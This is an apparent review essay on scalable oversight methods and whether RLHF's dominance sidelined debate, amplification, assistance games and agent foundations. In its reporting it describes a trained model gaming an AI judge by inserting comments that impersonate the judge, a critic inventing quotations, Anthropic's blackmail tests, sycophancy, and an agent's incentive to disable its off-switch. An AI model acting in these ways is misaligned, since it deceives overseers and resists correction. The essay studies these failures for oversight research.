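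- Researchers tried it, got poor results and gave it up.

The prominence of RLHF could explain why few people studied an approach. It is a much weaker explanation for why an approach went unused if many researchers worked on it and couldn't make it good enough. Approaches that are still used as part of RLHF were hardly left aside.

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling were attempts to extend learning from human feedback to tasks that people can't judge unaided, rather than rivals of RLHF. Christiano, Amodei and Leike had all co-written the 2017 paper on the experiments with simulated robots. In 2018, Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the papers that proposed debate and iterated amplification, and Leike led the proposal for recursive reward modelling.

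### A debate over a claim the judge can't check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

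One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes in a long range. In a small version, the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). One system, Alice, falsely claims there are seven. She must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. The other system, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in turn.

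| Alice's claim | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now has to check only whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Bob could have traced the extra prime to a single number wherever she had hidden it. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false half to choose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first million numbers takes 20 rounds.

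Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge who can only check proposed answers can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. They stress that this is an analogy, since people are less reliable than an algorithm and no real debater is perfect. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. When the classifier was given six pixels of each image, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

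The prime-number example assumes that Bob knows which half of Alice's total is wrong. In 2020, Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes described debates in which the honest side can tell that there is an error but not where it is. As Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) explain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short reply. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

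Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, fixed a different weakness. In the original scheme, an honest debater might need a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In their version, a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many. Brown-Cohen and others proposed a further scheme in 2025, aimed at obfuscated arguments, so theorists were still finding and fixing faults in debate several years after RLHF had become standard.

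### What experiments on debate have found

Debate between language models was not practical until the models improved. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI dialogue was still far from human performance, so they tested debate with images. In the first experiments on reading comprehension, published in 2022, people served as both debaters and judges, and debate did not significantly help the judges.

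Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and software checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debaters can quote a text that contains the truth.

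When the judge can't see the story being debated, debate may help only because it brings out evidence the judge hasn't seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each task. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant often has to defend a wrong answer.

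Researchers also tried letting the AI choose which answer to defend, as a model in training would. In consultancy, where the AI had no opponent, the judge was just as likely to believe it when its answer was wrong as when it was right. The judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers in debate, where an opponent could point out mistakes. Training a model on the judge's verdicts in consultancy could therefore reinforce its errors, and debate reduces that risk.

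In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so developers may be able to skip most of the debate.

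*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent test with people. It used claims about ten unfamiliar technologies, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The table compares the results with those of Khan and colleagues.

| Judges | Task | Accuracy alone | With consultancy | With debate |
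|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan) | Stories they hadn't read | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models (Khan) | Stories they hadn't read | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People (Carro) | Unfamiliar technologies | 41% | 49%, in a group that began at 51% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro) | Unfamiliar technologies | 85% | – | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro) | Unfamiliar technologies | 85% | – | 79% |

Debate helped the people in Carro's study, but they scored 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each result rests on roughly a hundred people. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. The results for AI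 judges are more worrying for developers, who would want AI models to judge most debates because people are slow and expensive.

### Training by debate

These experiments measured how well judges perform. To compete with RLHF, debate would also have to work for training a model, and Google DeepMind published the strongest evidence that it can only in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and its verdict became the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

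Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steady accuracy matters more than the two-point higher peak, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

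In early runs of debate training, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think fooling the judge is the default result of debate training without such limits. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, although letting the other side reply made up for much of the damage. Debate also took more training steps, and mathematics has clear right answers, unlike many of the questions people would most want help with.

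Debate is therefore an approach that researchers have studied but companies have not deployed. The lack of a working demonstration explains this better than neglect does. RLHF produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones in 2020, six years before debate training had a comparable success. More researchers might have shortened that gap, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Reviews can also lag behind the experiments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, which was out of date by then, although the review is right that experiments at scale are limited.

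### Breaking a task into smaller ones

Iterated amplification trains an AI system to imitate a person who has help from copies of that system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person divides this task into smaller questions, copies of the AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer in one step. The improved AI can handle harder sub-questions, so the next round produces better answers.

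The method worked on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. They also note that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

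Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to RLHF's reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training an AI to write a fantasy novel. A person would take far too long to read every draft, so developers would first use ordinary reward modelling to train assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development. With their help, a person could judge whole novels and train the novel-writing AI, which could then help to judge something harder.

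Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and that each assistant's task is simpler than the one it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues described it as an instance of iterated amplification, and left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow from one level to the next. Ji and colleagues present it as a way to extend reward modelling to more complex tasks, so a newcomer would reasonably classify it as RLHF.

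Developers have absorbed parts of both ideas into RLHF. In 2021, OpenAI researchers including Christiano and Leike trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising sections and then summarising the summaries, with human feedback on each step. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code to the people who rate it. Raters who had its help did better than those who didn't 60% of the time, and OpenAI said it was starting to build such critics into its RLHF labelling. Using a critic this way is recursive reward modelling with a single level of assistance. Researchers have done much less testing of the longer chains in the 2018 papers, in which each generation of AI helps to train the next. One obstacle is that nobody can easily check the result of a task too hard for people to judge.

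### Whether laboratories use these methods

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in October that "there is no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. This appears correct for debate, iterated amplification and the longer chains of recursive reward modelling, which no leading company has announced using to train a commercial model. Companies disclose little about their training, so they may have used these methods without saying so.

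The statement is too strong if it covers every use of AI to help people supervise it. In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presented OpenAI's automatic code reviewer as an example of scalable oversight. It checks every change that the company's programmers propose to its internal code, and more than 80% of their reactions were positive. However, in a blog post of the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer as a monitor of finished output, which is different from training a model's goals. The reviewer and the code-writing system are also parts of the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes.

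Which approaches were left aside also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Shen and colleagues include Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its commercial models, so by their classification one form was in production before the first surveys of language-model alignment appeared. Laboratories have mostly adopted AI help with individual judgements, which fits easily into an existing RLHF pipeline.

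### The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team

These methods may also have gone no further because they lost their institutional home. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Scalable oversight was to provide the training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge.

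Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. His account suggests that scalable oversight competed with product work in general for the company's resources and lost, but he didn't blame the status of RLHF as a method.

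The closure came too late to explain why RLHF had pulled ahead, since the leading laboratories were all using it by 2022. Research on scalable oversight mostly continued elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic to keep working on it, and both of Kenton's studies come from Google DeepMind. Governments now fund it too. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) acknowledges support from the alignment project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from the US National Science Foundation. These sponsors can pay for theory and small experiments, but they can't decide how a company trains its commercial models.

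### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two flaws in using it for alignment. A robot that copied the goals of a person making coffee would end up wanting coffee for itself, and a person who does a task as efficiently as possible may be a poor teacher. They proposed a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot earn the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to work out what the person wants in order to serve them.

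In one of their examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot might take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The best strategy therefore involves teaching the robot, because the person gives up 0.04 at the start to gain 3.2 later.

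Standard RLHF asks raters only which answer is better, so it has no equivalent of the teaching in an assistance game. The robot in an assistance game also stays uncertain about what people want, whereas a finished reward model gives every answer a definite score. These differences in approach make assistance games a better example of a rival to RLHF than debate is.

The main difficulty with such games has been computing good behaviour, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this problem is exponentially easier than the general one for two players with private information, but warned that it may still be very challenging. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses a Minecraft-like building task, earlier studies used small grids and about ten possible reward settings or fewer. The wishes of a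 chatbot's users are far more varied.

Theorists were still working on the problem in 2026. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning as still intractable while a robot is running, and gives exact solutions only for cases where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for learning over repeated rounds that guarantee results approaching about 63% of the best possible. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant can agree on a code beforehand.

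Researchers have studied assistance games for a decade without scaling them up to language models. The most direct explanation is that doing so is difficult, but the developers of RLHF also had a reason to prefer another route. Christiano and colleagues argued in their amplification paper that inferring what people would want on tasks beyond their abilities requires an accurate model of human thinking, and that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the right model. They made this argument five years before the main surveys of language-model alignment appeared, so the surveys can't have caused the split. The surveys may have done more to keep newcomers away from assistance games afterwards, since most of those compared earlier don't discuss the approach.

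### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal agent would reason, rather than of today's systems. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the agenda in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. The agenda's questions include how an agent should judge mathematical claims it has no time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

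Another question is how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. If an agent earns 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off first, it has a reason to disable the switch. If it earns 11 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Leike and colleagues list both incentives among the problems that alignment has to solve. If the agent earns 10 points either way, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successors. MIRI's researchers published an analysis of this problem in 2015 but did not find a complete solution.

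This is the clearest case of an approach that few people studied. Conferences accepted only a handful of papers on it in 2020 and in 2025. Few people worked on it even before anyone applied RLHF to language models, so RLHF can't be the original reason for the neglect. The work requires unusual mathematical training, and it has not produced a method that developers could try on a language model and compare with RLHF.

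MIRI's own decisions did more visible damage. In late 2020 it reported that a newer research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it stopped supporting its agent foundations team, whose members left to continue independently. The approach thus lost its main supporter because MIRI had become pessimistic about the whole field, including RLHF. RLHF may have contributed indirectly, since it helped make language models useful and their rapid progress probably added to MIRI's pessimism.

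### Disputes about whose preferences count

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all aim to help a judge reach better verdicts. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences an AI system should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. Sociotechnical critics, who study technology together with the people and institutions around it, consider those questions central.

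In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that RLHF has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety and ethics. They object to the instruction to pick the less harmful of two answers, because one is preferred even when both are harmful. They also object to leaving crowdworkers to interpret words such as "harmless", as Anthropic did for its 2022 comparisons. A model that has learned to avoid harmful language may become evasive when asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

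Their alternative comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed from the study of accidents. System safety engineers examine the users, the organisation and the rules as well as the software, because a component that works as designed can still contribute to an accident. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, they would ask who relies on it, who notices its mistakes and who has the authority to withdraw it. Comparisons between answers would not settle those questions. The argument is conceptual, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not test whether their approach would make a deployed system safer.

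Other critics want to reform RLHF. The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue for a more diverse group of raters. They don't require each rater to be balanced, because people with different backgrounds can expose each other's blind spots. Developers could recruit such a group without changing the algorithm, although a standard reward model would still treat the raters' disagreements as noise. In 2023, Anthropic tried a related idea by training an experimental model on principles drawn up with about 1,000 members of the American public.

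Spizzirri doubts that any choice of raters would be enough. A content moderator, for example, has to weigh free expression against users' safety, and Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that there is no correct way to weigh them. The meaning of a value can also change after training. Users may "consent" to something only because an AI system has won their trust, which the people who wrote its rules might not have foreseen. Spizzirri therefore objects to any target that stops being revised. Spizzirri's alternative, a system whose values keep developing through social interaction, is still untested.

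Developers have adopted some of the proposals that they could turn into new data or written principles. Proposals that would give outsiders power over when and how a company uses a model have had much less effect on alignment training. Commercial interests may explain this better than the influence of review articles, since such proposals would limit a company's control over its products.

A canon's influence is easier to see in the choice of criteria. Askell and colleagues chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were "simple and memorable". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues find that later papers on RLHF use the same or similar words and change little in practice to deal with their vagueness. A newcomer who learned these criteria from a survey, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, would have had less reason to ask who chose them, although the reviewers didn't invent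 them.

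## Whether the prominence of RLHF changed safety research priorities

Debate, assistance games and agent foundations stayed small largely for reasons unrelated to RLHF, but RLHF could still have changed the priorities of safety research overall. Researchers who would otherwise have tested for dangerous abilities or studied how models work internally might have taken laboratory jobs improving preference training instead. Counts of papers and grants show little sign of this on a large scale, but most begin too late or use categories too broad to rule it out.

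### What would count as a change

A change in priorities here means a shift in papers, people, money or company effort compared with what would have happened if RLHF had not become prominent. Staffing records alone cannot show such a shift, because they don't show what a laboratory would have done without RLHF. Suppose a laboratory has 10 safety researchers, 5 of them working on interpretability, and three years later has 100, with 30 on interpretability. Interpretability's share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but its staff has grown sixfold. If the laboratory would have sold less without RLHF and employed only 20 safety researchers, half of them on interpretability, then RLHF added 20 interpretability researchers. If it would have employed 100 anyway and kept half on interpretability, then RLHF reduced their number by 20.

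It is hard to tell whether RLHF's prominence changed safety research priorities, because the leading laboratories had all adopted it by 2022, leaving no similar group without RLHF for comparison. Timing is little help, because several events could explain why a line of research grew or shrank in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month, ending grants from its charitable fund, which had given $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August of that year. In 2023 the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes.

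### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each in the single category that fitted it best.

| Approach | Papers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | RLHF, AI feedback, debate, iterated amplification |
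| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Working out how a model computes its output |
| Robustness | 10 | Acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power |
| Honest AI | 3 | Getting models to report what they believe |
| Safety by design | 2 | New kinds of system, for example with formal proofs |
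| Unlearning | 2 | Removing dangerous abilities |
| Model organisms | 1 | Building models that misbehave, in order to study them |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Risks from AI systems interacting |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do |

Human feedback is the largest category, with 39% of the papers, but it combines RLHF with debate and amplification, two of the approaches that RLHF supposedly displaced. RLHF alone must account for less than 39%, but the published totals don't include a separate figure for it.

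Delaney and colleagues also considered three commercial reasons for a company to do each kind of research: its reputation, regulation, and the usefulness of its products. RLHF serves all three, because it makes chatbots less likely to offend people, less likely to produce text that the law may forbid, and much more helpful. Debate and amplification were too undeveloped to improve a current product, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods in this category that bring commercial benefits quickly. If they are right, the academic literature is not needed to explain RLHF's large share of company research, because few other safety techniques did as much for sales.

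The study is now more than two years old. It starts in the month when InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API, so it has no earlier period for comparison. It also leaves out unpublished work, which may be a serious gap for robustness, since publishing a defence can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues thought research on model organisms might progress slowly without outside support, because companies had little reason to do it, but Anthropic has since published several such studies, including its 2025 blackmail tests.

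### A longer and wider count

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution, they found that safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

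The companies' safety research is concentrated in two categories, pre-release alignment and testing and evaluation, and work in both accelerated. Their research on ethics and bias declined, leaving that subject mainly to universities. These differences between categories come closer to showing a change in priorities than a single total would. But the alignment category includes research on deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, so it could have grown without any new papers on RLHF.

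Strauss and colleagues note that the InstructGPT paper seems to be missing from their data, apart from an earlier announcement with no citations attached. The paper had about 13,000 citations at the time, while all of OpenAI's work has only 17,709 in their dataset. Its absence hardly affects the number of papers, but it means the citation totals greatly understate the influence of RLHF.

Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. One of the least studied areas is closely connected to RLHF, because raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and training on their preferences can make a model flatter its users. A keyword search for this and similar behaviour, including persuasion and addictive design, found the equivalent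 of six company papers and 16 university papers. The companies' heavy use of RLHF evidently didn't lead them to publish much about this side effect.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the concentration on alignment to commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI causes a human catastrophe. They do not test this interpretation. The concern with existential risk is older than the use of RLHF on language models, so if it contributed, some of the concentration on alignment would probably have occurred without RLHF.

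In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) counted papers on AI safety in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language conferences. They found about 600 in 2022, or 9% of all papers, and over 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. They sorted the papers by type of harm, not by method, so it's unclear how many concerned RLHF. The most studied harms were information hazards, such as false statements, and discrimination and hate speech. Only ten of the 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned harm to people's thinking or mental health.

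Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including that companies favour problems that affect customers' trust, that researchers choose problems on which they can make quick progress, and that academics follow the industry because it has the money, computing power and staff. They say the list relies heavily on their own perception. If academics do follow the industry, a company's choice of RLHF would spread directly to universities, as academics would study and try to improve whatever the companies had built.

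### Where the grants went

If RLHF had drawn money away from other safety work, grant records might show some sign of it. AI safety grants with a stated sum and purpose total about $764 million from the field's beginnings to mid-2026. The largest share, $326 million, went to building up the field through fellowships, regranting funds and government programmes.

None of the itemised grants is classified under RLHF or reward modelling, although there are many papers on those topics. Mechanistic interpretability received only about $1 million, roughly one thirty-seventh of what it would have received if funding were proportional to the number of papers. Scalable oversight and agent foundations received more than their proportional share. Donors therefore did not abandon the alternatives in favour of RLHF, at least in grants with a stated purpose.

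The simplest explanation for the gap is that companies paid for most research on RLHF and much of the research on interpretability out of their own budgets, and grant records omit that spending. The records can also leave out indirect support. In March 2017, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, three months before OpenAI and DeepMind published the RLHF experiments with simulated robots. That grant would not be classified as funding for RLHF, but it may have helped pay for some RLHF research.

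Evaluations had no itemised grants before 2024 and have since received about $97 million. This increase may overstate the change in priorities, because about $66 million of it consists of programme budgets in Canada, Australia and the European Union. These are planned sums, some spread over four or five years, for institutes with several tasks, and classifying them as evaluations funding is a judgement. Investments are counted separately from grants. The interpretability start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors, about 50 times the itemised grants for all interpretability research. Comparing funding with publications is useful for finding large gaps but provides very weak evidence about why they exist.

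### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Critics have argued that research on RLHF did harm by making AI systems more profitable, hiding their faults, and occupying people who could have worked on harder problems. The essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (2024) makes strong versions of the first two arguments. Much of the essay depends on a forecast that AI systems will fight one another without restraint, too fast for people to give feedback, and a commenter replied that the real disagreement might be about that forecast. But someone who rejects the forecast could still accept that a more useful product attracts investment and that better behavior can hide a bad motive.

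The main text on the other side is *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* by Christiano (2023), one of RLHF's developers. He guesses that all his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. In the comments, one critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

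Christiano first called that estimate unreasonable, then accepted that it might be about right once the critic explained that total investment, broadly defined, was $200 billion to $500 billion. On those figures, ChatGPT added 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that its release had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic thought RLHF deserved at least half the credit, which on the critic's figures would make its own contribution at least four to eight weeks. All these numbers are guesses, but the two were arguing about weeks, not years. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, an effect that is harder to quantify.

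Christiano and the critic still disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, because the underlying model had improved and anyone could now talk to it easily. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened users in early 2023 and had apparently been trained without RLHF. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The claim that Sydney was trained without RLHF was a guess from outside the company, so its behavior is weak evidence about RLHF's contribution.

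OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with a model trained only on demonstrations is better evidence that RLHF improved the answers. How much that improvement helped attract customers or investment is unknown, and Christiano's point about access could still be right.

### Did good behaviour pass for safety?

RLHF rewards behaviour that looks good to a rater, so a model can learn to hide a fault instead of correcting it. According to *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, this makes people think alignment is tractable and removes the visible problems that researchers would need to study. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately give them weak overseers and check the results with stronger ones. RLHF even makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer.

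Anthropic's blackmail tests lend some support to both sides. The models' good behaviour in ordinary chats had not carried over to situations where they acted on their own, roughly as the critics had feared. But the company's researchers looked for the problem, published what they found and changed the training, so they at least had not assumed that good behaviour in chats meant the models were safe.

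People can think well of current language models and still worry about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. He is a specialist, and executives, politicians or customers may draw a simpler conclusion from a polite chatbot. Testing this would require surveys of their beliefs before and after using one, or records showing that good behaviour in chat counted as evidence of safety in release decisions.

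Christiano himself wants the field to reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and to require an argument that a particular project addresses an important failure.

### Was RLHF a necessary first step?

Christiano says that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and so had no interest in its deeper difficulties. He was already interested in iterated amplification, but it and the other ambitious proposals needed a system that could learn from such judgements. He worked on RLHF partly to make those proposals possible. He thinks the work also gave researchers experience of turning theories into working systems.

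Later work does build on methods from RLHF, including the critics that help OpenAI's raters and the debate training at Google DeepMind. But Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and the division of tasks to give interesting results on models about a hundredth the size of those that turned out to be needed. He says the most compelling argument against the value of his work is that researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited small models.

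Defenders also say that RLHF would have arrived anyway, because companies needed their models to do what customers asked. Even the critical essay accepts that somebody else would probably have invented it, which would mean its inventors made little difference. This argument implies that the early work did less good as well as less harm. If companies would have developed RLHF by, say, 2023, the early work gave safety researchers a few years' head start, and its value depends on how they used that time. The critic in the discussion similarly complained that people had defended RLHF research both as inevitable and as something that would not happen without them.

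Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that doing it early allowed work on the next problem to begin sooner. Some details of its development could have gone differently. In 2017 he considered using feedback produced by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. A first attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to continue. With a different manager or a little less persistence, RLHF might have reached language models later, but companies would probably have needed some such method before long.

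### The argument from neglect

Some people who accept that RLHF was worth developing think safety researchers should now leave it to others. They argue that companies will use human feedback by default because their products need it, so researchers with limited time should look for the ways it will fail and work on those. This argument is much stronger now than in 2017, when few people worked on RLHF and none of the leading companies sold a product that depended on it.

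However, whether a project is neglected depends on its aim. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, tried to push the error rate of a reward model extremely low, which a company with a product to release might not bother to do. Christiano's list of worthwhile projects includes getting correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge them, and preventing failures too rare to appear in the training data. A researcher could reasonably decline to work on making DPO cheaper and still choose one of these projects.

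### Whether other safety work was crowded out

Crowding out means that one activity grows by taking people or money from another. If RLHF had this effect on interpretability, it should have been strongest in 2023 and 2024, when RLHF was growing fastest. The yearly arXiv counts, for the same searches as before, grew as follows:

| Year | RLHF and related terms | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety phrases |
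|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | × 1.7 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| 2023 | × 6.4 | × 1.5 | × 2.1 |
| 2024 | × 3.7 | × 2.1 | × 2.5 |
| 2025 | × 1.8 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

Interpretability had 257 papers in 2024, well short of the roughly 416 it would have had if it had kept pace with the general safety count after 2022. By 2025 it had nearly caught up, with 657 papers against an expected 723. Temporary crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would thousands of newcomers starting with subjects that needed only access to a chatbot, such as ways of tricking it, while interpretability kept all its researchers and recruited more slowly. The number of interpretability papers rose every year, so any diversion only slowed the field's growth.

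The careers of RLHF's own developers also suggest that it did not keep safety researchers from other work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Geoffrey Irving, who led the team that first applied RLHF to language models, had taken it up as a step towards debate. Jan Leike went on to lead work on scalable oversight. These three were the most likely to stay with RLHF, and all of them moved on or tried to. Any large diversion of talent would have to be among the less famous engineers who joined the companies after 2022, and nobody seems to have followed their careers.

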